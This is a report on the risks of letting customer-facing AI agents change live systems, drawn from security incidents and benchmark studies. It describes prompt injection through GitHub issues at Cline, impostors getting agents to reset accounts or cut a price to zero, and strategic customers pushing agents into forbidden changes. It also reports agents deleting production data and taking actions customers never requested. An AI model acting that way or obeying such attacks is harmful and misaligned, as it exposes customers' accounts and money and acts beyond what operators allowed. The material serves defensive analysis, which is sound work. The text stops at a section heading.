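# Giving customer-facing AI agents authority to change live production systems

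## What does it mean to let customers direct changes to a live system?

A customer-facing AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that talks with a company's customers and can act on the company's computer systems during the conversation. It may correct an address, cancel an order, refund a payment or reset a password. Companies have used chatbots for customer support for years, but those chatbots mostly gave scripted answers, and employees handled requests to move money or change account data. Willing (2026), in *When AI Agents Take Actions*, calls the employee in that role the "authorization gatekeeper", the person who decided whether the change should happen. When an agent makes the change itself, no one fills that role unless the company builds a replacement.

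*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as having at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software", the ordinary code that gives the model tools to act with. The request covers only systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously. A wrong change can do more than mislead the person in the conversation, because it stays in the database afterwards and other software keeps using it, so that the warehouse prints the wrong label or the bank sends money it shouldn't.

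Take an invented company that posts its subscribers a water-testing kit every month and shows them their results as a chart on its website. The company is the *operator*: it deploys the agent and owns the system that the agent changes. The subscriber, or anyone posing as one, is the *end user*. Four messages arrive:

- Change my delivery address.
- Change my recovery email (the address that receives a link when somebody has forgotten the password).
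- Refund $40.
- Fix the chart that displays wrongly on my phone.

### From a message to a changed row

The delivery address is the simplest of the four. The company keeps its subscribers in a database table with one row for each person, and the address is one entry in that row. The model has no direct way to touch it. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a *tool call*, a structured request to another program that consists of a tool's name and the values to use. The operator's own code does the rest:

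1. The operator's program sends the subscriber's message to the model, along with a list of the available tools and the values that each one needs.
2. The model returns a tool call, for example `find_customer(email = "r.hale@example.com")`, and stops.
3. The operator's code runs the search and sends the matching record back to the model.
4. The model returns a second call, `update_delivery_address(customer = 5521, address = "14 Alder Street")`.
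5. The operator's code overwrites the address in row 5521 and reports success.
6. The model, with no more tools to call, writes to the subscriber that the next kit will go to Alder Street.

A careful operator adds a check before the fifth step. In an example from Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, the agent first confirms that the warehouse has not yet picked the order, because a new address won't redirect a parcel that has already left.

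The row changes only at step five. If the model writes "I've updated your address" without making the tool call, the address does not change. The operator's code can also refuse a tool call, however persuasive the preceding conversation was. The model receives each tool's description and each call's result, but not the code that runs in between, so a limit the operator writes into that code does not depend on the model's judgment.

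Tools that the model's maker runs on its own servers are an exception. Anthropic runs web search and sandboxed code execution this way, among other tools, and the operation has usually finished by the time the operator's program receives the response. An operator who wants to run its own check before such an operation has to leave the tool switched off.

### Production, staging and program code

Row 5521 is in *production*, the live software and data that customers are using. Most software companies also keep a copy called *staging*, where engineers can try a change without affecting production. Staging protects customers only if an agent working there cannot also change production. In July 2025, for example, the coding platform Replit's agent deleted a user's production database. An address change has to be made directly in production, because changing the address in staging would not change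 where the parcel goes.

Fixing the chart takes more steps because the fault is in the code that draws it, not in the subscriber's row, and every subscriber's browser runs that same code. An engineer edits a separate copy of the code and opens a *pull request* (some platforms call it a merge request), which is a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. In the pull request, colleagues can see exactly which lines would change, run tests, and object or approve. *Deployment*, the step that puts the new version into production, follows the merge. Some companies deploy by hand on a fixed day. Others deploy automatically after every merge, which makes approving the pull request the last decision a person makes.

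An AI model can make the edit and open the pull request. The subscriber who complained about her phone has then set off a change to everyone's chart, and she could not have known that from the message she wrote.

### The other two parties

Suppliers are involved as well as the operator and the end user. Few operators build the whole system themselves. They rent the model, the servers and often the connectors between the agent and their billing software, and a mistake by any of these third parties can reach the customer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives a hypothetical example. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without a thorough review and grants broad access at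 start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only once, at the start, and the attacker reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack requires no error by the model and no malice from any customer.

Other customers are the fourth party and the easiest to forget, because they take no part in the conversation. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested a case in which a lookup in a simulated shop matched two people. When the lookup showed only one record, with or without a count of the matches, many agents edited that record. When it returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked their data to the person in the chat.

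One repair tested in the paper, showing the agent every match, reduced both harms, but even a masked list revealed the other customer's street name. Another lookup took a street from the user and compared it with the records on the server, out of the agent's sight. With that version, the agent completed nearly as many tasks as in the ordinary one-customer case, and neither harm could happen if the user told the truth. The results show that the design of a lookup tool can determine whose account changes, but not how often two records collide in a real shop, because the customers were synthetic and the researchers constructed the collision on purpose.

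### Why a customer is not an employee

Many companies already let their staff direct an agent with access to customer records, and letting customers do the same may seem a small step. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes how an adviser at the cosmetics company can now issue a discount code by typing a prompt, which used to mean clicking through about 15 screens over 10 minutes. Shoppers at two of the company's brands also use AI to track orders and get answers.

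The adviser could issue discount codes before she had the agent, so for her it saves clicks. A shopper using the same agent would gain that power for the first time, entirely through the agent's access. Security engineers call the resulting weakness a *confused deputy*. The Australian Signals Directorate describes it as a user with few privileges manipulating an agent with many into doing what the user could not do directly.

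The first problem is confirming who is asking. An employer has seen its adviser's papers and given her a login, whereas a support chat may have only an email address and whatever the person typed. Plenty of people already pose as customers. Willing cites figures from the fraud-prevention company Sift showing that 83% of organisations experienced at least one account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of someone else's account, in 2024. Willing also gives projected losses of $17 billion for 2025, up from $13 billion a year earlier. These figures cover takeovers by any route, so they are weak evidence of how much agents add to the problem, but an operator should still expect impostors in the chat from the first day. Some callers, Willing adds, will be AI agents sent by customers, and a security question about a first pet is useless against them because software doesn't forget the answer.

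The customer also has had no training and has signed no employment contract. An adviser learns when the warehouse closes its orders and which requests need a second look, and she can lose her job for ignoring what she has learned. The subscriber with the broken chart has no reason to know that the chart is shared. She can do harm in good faith by making a vague request or by describing a symptom as if it were the cause.

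Customer-facing agents can also serve very large numbers of people. In a testimonial published by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the money-transfer company Zepz says it connects more than 100 million people and that its AI assistant answers 67% of customer inquiries through self-service. If one person in ten thousand on a service that size were dishonest, there would be ten thousand dishonest users. A human adviser who hears the same odd story from three callers in a morning will probably mention it to a colleague. But an AI agent that starts each conversation afresh will treat the thousandth attempt like the first, unless the operator has built a way to count attempts across conversations.

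### Three kinds of change

Whether an operator can safely allow a change depends partly on what the change affects. An agent's *change authority* is the set of changes the operator allows it to make, including which objects it can change, for whom and within what limits. A change's *reach* is the number of people or records it can affect.

Some changes affect only **the customer's own record**, such as a new delivery address, a new recovery email or a refund. Most of the products now on sale make changes of this kind, which saves the operator manual work. AWS points out that when a customer calls about a bill, a human adviser has to check the customer's file, the payment history and the company's policies, then open a case by hand, all while keeping the caller engaged.

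An agent can do most of that and then complete the task. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an example that AWS announced on 30 November 2026. Amazon Connect Customer is a system that companies rent to run their support lines. Its agents could already report an order's status, but for a return they had to bring in an employee, which often put the customer on hold. With a new feature called Resolutions, the agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates the return address and issues the refund. It brings in an employee only if the amount exceeds a limit the company approved in advance, or if the case calls for human judgment. At a company with a $50 limit, the agent would issue a routine $40 refund without any employee seeing it.

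A companion feature predicts from a customer's history and browsing why she is about to get in touch, and can begin a return before she opens the chat window. AWS puts its accuracy at recognising a caller's intent above 90%, which still leaves room for many wrong guesses, and the customer has not quite asked for a return that starts this way. Wheatley also mentions new evaluation tools that identify agents that hand too many cases to humans. Companies will use these tools to cut handoffs, including some in which an employee would have caught a mistake.

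A change with small reach can still do serious harm. The delivery address and the recovery email may sit in neighbouring columns of the same row, and the tool calls that change them look almost identical. A thief who changes the delivery address gets a water-testing kit, but one who changes the recovery email can request a password link and take over the account. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, issued by six agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out changing the recovery email and probably issuing the refund, so companies already use agents for more than the guidance recommends.

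**Settings or data that others share.** None of the four requests involves these, but such requests are common when a company's customers are themselves businesses. Merchants who sell through Amazon are its customers, and Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*, announced that they can have an agent restock goods and adjust prices around the clock. The merchant sets the limits, and the system keeps an audit trail. Merchants no longer have to watch their stock all day, and Amazon presumably has fewer items out of stock. But every shopper who views the item sees the new price, and the end user who sets the limits is the merchant, whose interests sometimes differ from the shoppers'.

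A change to **program code** affects everyone who runs the product. Allowing such changes appeals to operators because small faults stop piling up. *Your Support Team Should Ship Code* (Orr, 2025) describes how this works at Zapier, which connects other companies' software through more than 8,000 integrations, any of which may break when the other company changes something. An internal agent called Scout reads each new support ticket, sorts it by type and judges whether it can fix the fault. If so, it writes a pull request and attaches it to the ticket. A support employee tests whether the fix solves the customer's problem and sends it back for another attempt if it doesn't. An engineer then reviews it.

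Orr reports that Scout writes 40% of the support team's fixes to integrations, and that support staff who used to finish one or two fixes a week now finish three or four. Engineers keep their time for harder work. Scout's judgments about a ticket's problem type and whether the problem is fixable are right 70–75% of the time, and Orr gives no accuracy figure for the code itself. Because two people read every pull request, errors at that rate mainly take up the reviewers' time. The Zapier customer starts the process by complaining and has no further say in it. If the water-testing company let its agent merge the chart repair without any employee reading the code, a subscriber's complaint about one phone could change what every subscriber sees.

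## What has gone wrong when outsiders could direct an agent with write access?

The best-documented case concerns account recovery, so it closely resembles the water-testing subscriber's request for a new recovery email. In March, Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that would help users around the clock with problems such as updating a password. Meta's *Customer support* product page carried the slogan "Solutions, not just suggestions" and listed password resets and account recovery among the assistant's jobs. By June, Meta was writing to state attorneys general about Instagram accounts that strangers had taken over through an AI-assisted recovery tool.

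### Meta's High Touch Support

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes High Touch Support, a tool that helps people who can't get into their Instagram accounts. A user can ask it to email a password-reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the user gave differed from the one on the account. It did not compare the two properly, and it sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and log in.

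The only protection against the takeover was two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Hackers could still request a reset for an account that had it switched on, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), but they could not get in. The fault in the recovery system did not disable this check because Instagram asks for the second proof at login, after the recovery system has finished.

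Meta reported to Maine that the breach began on 17 April 2026, that it discovered the breach on 31 May, and that 20,225 people were affected, an average of about 450 a day (Office of the Maine Attorney General, *Data Breach Notices*, 2026). The true number of thefts may be lower. In the Nebraska letter, which counted 37 people, Meta described its figure as an upper bound, and SecurityWeek reads the national total the same way. Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no second factor, and had probably been entered by an unauthorised person. Owners recovering their own accounts may have made some of those resets.

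Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure of 34,000 accounts. Meta's number is safer to use because the company gave it to a regulator and explained whom it had counted.

The stolen accounts included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. SecurityWeek mentions reports that thieves sold many well-known accounts on the dark web. An intruder could read private messages and see the owner's date of birth and contact details, though Meta says it does not know what anyone looked at. Meta's later *Notice of security incident* (2026) told users that intruders may also have entered Facebook and Threads accounts linked to the stolen ones.

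Meta took more than six weeks to notice the breach. Engadget, citing the news site 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. If that is right, some people knew about it at least two months before Meta found the problem, and more than two weeks before the date Meta gives for the start of the breach. Victims also told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about their problem.

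On the day of the discovery, Meta switched the tool off and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty code had produced. It then required proof of ownership to enter potentially affected accounts and told users to choose new passwords. In the letter, Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. By 12 June it was telling users that it had fixed the bug. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, mentions people who reported continuing hacks while Meta was already notifying victims, so there is some doubt about whether the thefts stopped at once. According to Android Authority, Meta paused only this tool and kept its broader plans for AI.

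### Two explanations and two different checks

In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the hackers say they asked Meta's support chatbot to change the email address associated with the target account, and that it did. Meta gave Nebraska a different account, writing that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blaming "a bug in a separate code path".

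Only Meta can see its server records, but a company writing to a regulator has reasons to describe a fault as narrowly as possible. The hackers' videos and screenshots show the conversation but not the code behind it. One screenshot shows a person asking for a verification code to be sent to an address that was not on the account, which fits either explanation. Krebs on Security (2026) asked Meta about the claims in one video and got no answer, although a Meta spokesman had said publicly that the company had resolved the issue.

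If Meta is right, the check belongs in the code that sends the reset link. That code should look up the address on file, compare it with the one in the request and refuse if they differ. A more suspicious model would have been a poor substitute, because a model can't compare an address with one it hasn't seen. Tests of the chatbot's conversation might also have missed the fault, which by Meta's account occurred after the conversation.

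Meta's phrase "separate code path" also suggests that the address comparison belonged inside the function that sends the link. If the company's other recovery routes did compare the addresses, engineers had added the check to individual routes and missed one. A check inside that function would have covered every route, including any that Meta added later for an AI agent.

If the hackers are right, comparing addresses can't solve the problem, because an assistant with authority to attach new addresses will always be handling ones that don't match the old. Before such a change, the operator needs proof from something the owner already controls, such as the old inbox or a registered phone. A code sent to the new address isn't enough, because it shows only that the person asking can read the new inbox. By the hackers' account, Meta gave the agent authority over the most sensitive entry in the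 record without a reliable way to verify who was asking.

Both explanations place the check in the operator's own software, outside the model. Both could also be partly true, since a hacker who asks to link an address and then receives a reset link there may not know or care which operation the server performed. In either case the tool was a confused deputy, because it had the power to send a reset link and strangers used that power by asking it to.

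The repair shuts out the people who most need a recovery assistant, a drawback that Meta does not mention in its letter. People who still have their old inbox can usually use the ordinary "forgot password" link, but those who have lost it will fail a strict comparison. The security blog Cybersecguru, quoted by Krebs on Security, says that recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, and presumes that Meta introduced the assistant to spare legitimate users that trouble. An operator who adds the comparison therefore needs another route for customers who have lost their inbox, probably an employee who can examine other evidence of identity.

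### An email address in place of a login at ServiceNow

A few months earlier, a security researcher had found an even weaker identity check in software from ServiceNow, which large organisations use to handle internal requests. An employee might ask its chatbot, Virtual Agent, for a new laptop. Employees can also reach the chatbot through outside programs such as Slack, so ServiceNow has to work out which employee is typing.

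Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found that some of these outside connections accepted an email address as identification, without a password or second factor. A shared credential was supposed to protect the connections, but ServiceNow had shipped the same one to every customer. Anyone on the internet who had that credential and knew an administrator's email address could interact with the system as that administrator.

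Costello considers that this flaw carried relatively little risk by itself. An impostor could at most send a human support worker a message that seemed to come from a colleague, and would then have to fool that person. The danger came from an example AI agent that ServiceNow installed by default. This agent could create records in any table of the database, including the tables that hold user accounts and administrator rights. Costello used it in his demonstration to create a new account with full control of the system. The agent could run even if the organisation had never put it into service, as long as it had been left active.

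ServiceNow had set the agent's record-creating tool to ask for confirmation before each change, but the agent asked the impostor it was talking to. The missing checks were proof of identity at the start and approval from someone other than the requester before the change. The default agent also had far more authority than an example needs. In its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow classifies the problem as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

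As far as anyone knows, nobody used the flaw to do harm. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow repaired the systems it hosts by replacing the shared credential and removing the agent. In the public entry for the flaw, published on 12 January 2026, the US cyber-security agency CISA records exploitation as "none". ServiceNow has also said that it has no evidence of any, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026). These statements are reassuring, but they don't prove that nobody exploited the flaw, because the system would have treated an impostor's actions as the real employee's.

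AppOmni sells a product that guards ServiceNow's agents, so its claim that this is the most severe AI-driven flaw yet found should be treated with some caution. Its warning that the fix covers only ServiceNow's own configuration is more convincing. A customer that builds an equally powerful agent and links accounts by email address would recreate the problem.

### A price field in a travel agent

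*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes a test that required no impersonation. Researchers used Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees build agents without programming, to make a travel-booking agent for an imaginary firm. They filled its database with invented customers and card numbers. Customers could book a trip, receive a summary and edit booking details such as the dates or number of guests. The researchers also gave the agent written instructions limiting what it should do.

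The editing tool could change any field of a booking, including the price. The researchers, posing as customers, got the agent to reduce a price from $1,000 to $0. Limiting which fields the tool could change would have prevented this. The written instructions did not prevent it because they applied only to the model's behavior, and the tool accepted any price the model supplied.

Booking lookups went wrong in a similar way. The researchers had chosen a tool that fetches one booking at a time, expecting it to limit each customer to one booking. When they asked about several booking numbers, Tenable's agent ran the tool several times and returned other customers' card details. The tool did not check whether a booking belonged to the person asking. The server-side street comparison in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* was a check of this kind.

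This was a demonstration, and no real customer lost anything. Tenable built the agent and chose its permissions, so the test shows that the mistake is easy to make but not how many companies have made it. That ease matters because the product is marketed as usable by people without technical training. Tenable advises operators to let an agent write only to particular fields, even if they have to split up a database to do so. The water-testing company's address tool already works this way. It accepts only a customer number and an address, so no conversation can make it change the price of a subscription.

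### A public issue tracker connected to Cline's releases

The fourth case involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. Users report faults on its public issue tracker on GitHub, the code-hosting site. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new report and give a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by filing a report.

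In its post-mortem, excerpted at length in *Postmortem* (skybrian, 2026), Cline explains that the agent's GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write to the issue tracker. But the maintainers had also allowed it to run commands on the machine where it worked. That work shared a store of reusable files with the job that published a test version of Cline every night, and the nightly job held publishing credentials that also worked for the main version. Cline had unintentionally created a path from a stranger's bug report to the software on every user's computer.

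Adnan Khan, a security researcher writing as adnanthekhan (2026), found in *Clinejection* that a fault report could carry a *prompt injection*, text that an agent reads as material but obeys as an instruction. He tried it on his own copy of the project, where the agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, obeyed every time. Later models may resist better, but an agent that sorts fault reports doesn't need to run arbitrary commands, and Khan recommended removing that ability. He also recommended that the release job stop using the shared files and that test versions have credentials that cannot publish the main version. Any one of these changes would have greatly reduced the harm the agent could do by obeying an injected instruction.

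Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times over the next five weeks. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, removing the agent within half an hour. While replacing its credentials for npm, the public registry from which developers install packages, Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. Cline then checked npm's management page, which wrongly showed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they held valid credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered that it had revoked everything.

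On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours. According to Cline's advisory, republished in the OSV vulnerability database as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change from the previous release was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source program, on the user's computer. Cline called this harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the rest of the package was unchanged. skybrian reasonably disagreed, because people who install one program have not agreed to install another. Either way, the users were lucky, because somebody could have used the same token to publish something far worse.

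Mild harm did occur in this case, and it was probably linked to the AI agent. Khan noticed signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in, but says the intruder's actual route is unclear.

Cline had also told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval. The unauthorised release bypassed that process because anyone with the token could publish to npm directly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that after the incident, Cline changed its publishing method to support OpenID Connect, which lets a release job prove its identity without a permanent stored token.

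### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, but the way they assemble these collections makes the number of entries unsuitable for estimating how often such failures happen.

The AI Incident Database builds its entries from published reports that people submit. For its entry on the Cline case, *Incident 1680* (2026), an editor collected five reports, two of them from Cline. An incident that nobody has reported elsewhere, such as a bad refund that a company quietly corrects, never appears. The editors also group similar events as "variants" of the first one, so if a hundred travel firms lost money through an editable price field, the database might show only one incident.

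The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor that relies more on software, publishing AI-generated summaries and explanations of why an event counts as an incident. One entry, *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026), covers a study of agents that operate desktop computers, by researchers from UC Riverside, Microsoft, Nvidia and elsewhere. The monitor classed the study's findings as harm that had really happened, so anyone who counts its entries will be counting research results together with events at real companies.

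The most ambitious attempt to quantify such material is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security company Cyera. It draws on 7,246 public records dated between September 2023 and May 2026, gathered from both of these collections, AI-safety research, the security press and online threads about production failures. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that mattered to businesses, of which 188 involved direct harm to an organisation with no outside attacker.

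The figure of 188 is uncertain. Elsewhere in the study, Halamish and Tokarev describe the same 188 as cases that involved production systems, which is a different criterion. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, and they do not explain how that relates to either 188 or 344. Some of the examples rest on a single user's complaint in a public issue tracker. The individual accounts may still be true, and the study is a useful catalogue of the ways agents go wrong. Its largest subgroup is 65 cases in which an agent deleted data or destroyed code.

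Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if agents were becoming more careful, and more public interest would produce more reports of the same number of accidents. Halamish and Tokarev believe they see only a fraction of the cases, since companies have little reason to publicise a leaked password or an excessive permission that they caught in time.

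A failure rate also needs a denominator, and no collection has one. Forty wrong refunds would be alarming among a thousand requests and unremarkable among ten million. The Meta case has an unusually exact count of people affected, but neither Meta's letter nor its filing in Maine gives the number of recovery requests the tool handled in those six weeks. Even with that number, the rate would describe one bug on one platform while criminals were exploiting it.

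Many of the recorded accidents also involved agents directed by insiders rather than outsiders. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the great majority of the 65 deletions to coding agents, which take their tasks from developers rather than customers. In the two best-known deletions, at Replit and at the car-rental software company PocketOS, the agents were working for people on the data owner's side. One of Cyera's examples involves a customer-service system, a Sears chatbot that exposed 3.7 million customer records, but the cause was a database open to the public, and the agent made no wrong change. The 188 cases exclude attackers, so they could not have included the Meta thefts, and Meta did not discover those until three days after Cyera published.

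Of the four cases in this section, only Meta's involved people posing as ordinary customers of a live service and making an agent change other customers' accounts. In Tenable's case, researchers played the customers of an agent they had built themselves. In ServiceNow's, an attacker would have impersonated an employee, and at Cline, anyone who filed a report could direct the agent. All four cases came to light because someone was attacking a system or looking for a way to attack it. If an agent misreads an honest customer's message and sends her parcel to the wrong street, she will complain to the company, which has no reason to tell anyone else.

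## How often do customer-service agents make a wrong change in tests?

Unlike people who collect incident reports, researchers who run a test know how many requests the agent handled and decide in advance which changes would be correct. Most tests of customer-service agents derive from *τ-bench* (2024), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues built at Sierra, a company that sells such agents.

### How τ-bench works

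τ-bench contains two invented businesses, an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written company policy and a set of tools, seven of which can change the shop's database, for example by cancelling an order or altering an address. A second language model plays the customer, following a private script that the agent never sees.

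One script is for a customer called Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief." The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should process the bottle's return and refund her credit card. It must also tell her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

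Yao and colleagues wrote every script so that the policy permits only one correct final database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the actual database with the correct one. The agent scores 1 if they match and its messages contained the required facts, and 0 otherwise, even if a refund was nearly correct.

An agent can score 0 without making a wrong change, either by changing nothing when it should have acted or by making the right change but quoting the wrong price. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed conversations from the shop. In 55% of them, the agent put a wrong detail into a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. In 25% it chose the wrong kind of action, and in 19% it finished only part of what the customer wanted.

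Those conversations came from GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models tested, which completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. When the researchers removed the company policy from its instructions, its shop score fell only to 56.8%, so it had apparently relied mostly on common sense there. On the airline tasks, where the baggage allowance depends on membership level and cabin class, removing the policy cut its score from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent is therefore likely to do worse for an operator with unusual rules than it would in a simple shop.

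### Success on every attempt

A customer-service agent meets the same request again and again, so an average score leaves out something an operator needs to know. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate:

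pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at changing a delivery address. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so pass^2 for this task is 50%. Pass^1 is 75%, and pass^4 is zero.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success at every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. That is the lowest pass^8 an agent with a 90% average can have. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has the same average, but its pass^8 is 90%. It is also much easier to manage, because the operator can find the tasks it fails and give them to an employee.

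In 2024, GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop, the rate at which it completed the same task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. It would have been about 2% if the model had a 61% chance at every task, and 61% if it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest. The result between the two suggests that it handled some requests reliably and others inconsistently.

An agent that makes 50,000 changes a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes 50 wrong ones every day. τ-bench, with 165 tasks, is too small to show that an agent is even that reliable. An operator would have to see about 3,000 correct changes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent goes wrong less than once in a thousand changes.

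### The scores in 2026

Models have since become much better at the original tasks. In June 2025, Sierra released τ²-bench, which added a telephone company. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that this company's customers can also use tools, as people do when a support line talks them through a repair. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) left the telephone company out of its experiments because the best score on it already exceeded 98%. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely score above 80% in all three businesses.

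In March 2026 Sierra added a harder test, τ-Banking. Its policy is spread over 698 documents, which the agent has to search during the conversation. The average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. For example, a customer may want to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit, and the agent has to discover that the two procedures interact and that their order matters.

At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. Scores reached only about 40% even when the researchers gave the agent the right documents, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, has since recorded 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3, which means these models still fail about half the tasks. Better grading may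 explain a little of the rise, since Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a corrected version of the test in August and reported slightly higher scores.

Some of the failures are wrong changes. Sierra found that many models carry out the expected actions correctly but then, without the customer's permission, take others that seem helpful. For example, an agent might correctly order a replacement card but also file a fraud dispute that the customer never requested.

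Voice agents do worse than text agents. On Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, text agents that reason before replying score about 85% on the older tasks, while voice agents score 26–38% when the simulated call includes background noise, accents and interruptions. The most common problem is the identity check, which fails if the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address. That usually leaves a genuine customer without help rather than changing somebody's account. However, Barres, who worked on the benchmarks, wrote in May that voice agents had taken about eight months to close most of the gap with text models that don't reason before replying.

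### Customers who push for forbidden changes

The simulated customers in τ-bench make ordinary requests and don't try to trick the agent. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, IBM, 2025) replaced them with customers who wanted something the policy forbids. The researchers selected 20 airline tasks in which the customer's request would break a rule, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must verify the customer before any sensitive action, and wrote 30 cases in which a customer tries to get round it. They ran each case four times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent performed the forbidden action.

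One experiment tested agents with two kinds of customer. The plain customer just asked for the forbidden change. Several cooperating models played the strategic customer, and they had read the company's policy and planned what to claim and what to leave out. GPT-4o made the forbidden airline change in 42.5% of attempts by the plain customer and 70.0% of attempts by the strategic one. Every customer in this experiment asked for something forbidden, so these are not rates for ordinary business.

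A dishonest customer can also close the chat and start again, so the relevant measure is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers write this as *pass@k*, which is different from pass^k. With four attempts, the strategic customer succeeded at least once in 85% of the airline cases, and the plain one in 60%.

GPT-4o followed the shop's verification rule far better, giving in to the strategic customer in 2.5% of attempts. The weakest model, Qwen2.5 70B, gave in 31.7% of the time. The shop's rule was probably easier to follow because the agent only had to remember one step that was the same for every customer. At the airline, the agent had to compare a customer's claim, such as having bought insurance, with the booking record, and it often took the customer's word instead.

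Nakash and colleagues tried three ways of strengthening the agent's instructions. Telling the model that the policy outranks the customer did little. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply helped most, but across the five models tested, strategic customers with four attempts still succeeded in more than 80% of the airline cases. The models are now old, the attackers knew the whole policy, and there were only 20 cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about an agent on sale in December 2026. The comparison between defences is more useful, because all three relied on the model to obey written instructions.

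*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested newer models against people trying to defraud a bank. The reported runs used 107 of its 150 scenarios, which were set at the invented bank from τ-Banking and gave an agent the ability to change contact details, reset card PINs and move money. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of four models, handled 64.5% of the scenarios safely, and gpt-oss-120b, the worst, handled 49.5%. The researchers supplied the relevant policy documents in these runs. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the documents itself, its score fell to 51.0%.

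All four models did worst on the nine scenarios involving *money mules*, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. No model handled more than two of them safely. A mule may be exactly who they say they are, so an identity check doesn't help. Pai and Xian write that "authentication is not authorization", meaning that proving who you are doesn't settle whether you may have what you ask for. Earlier parts of the conversation can matter too. A transfer between a customer's own accounts is routine, but the agent should refuse it if the customer has already revealed that the money belongs to someone else.

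These results are preliminary. Each model tried each scenario once, and another language model graded the transcripts without inspecting the database. An agent could also fail by refusing correctly but giving its human colleagues the wrong reason, so the failure rate includes more than wrong transfers. The test had no honest customers, so it can't measure how many legitimate requests a more cautious agent would turn away.

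### Rules enforced outside the model

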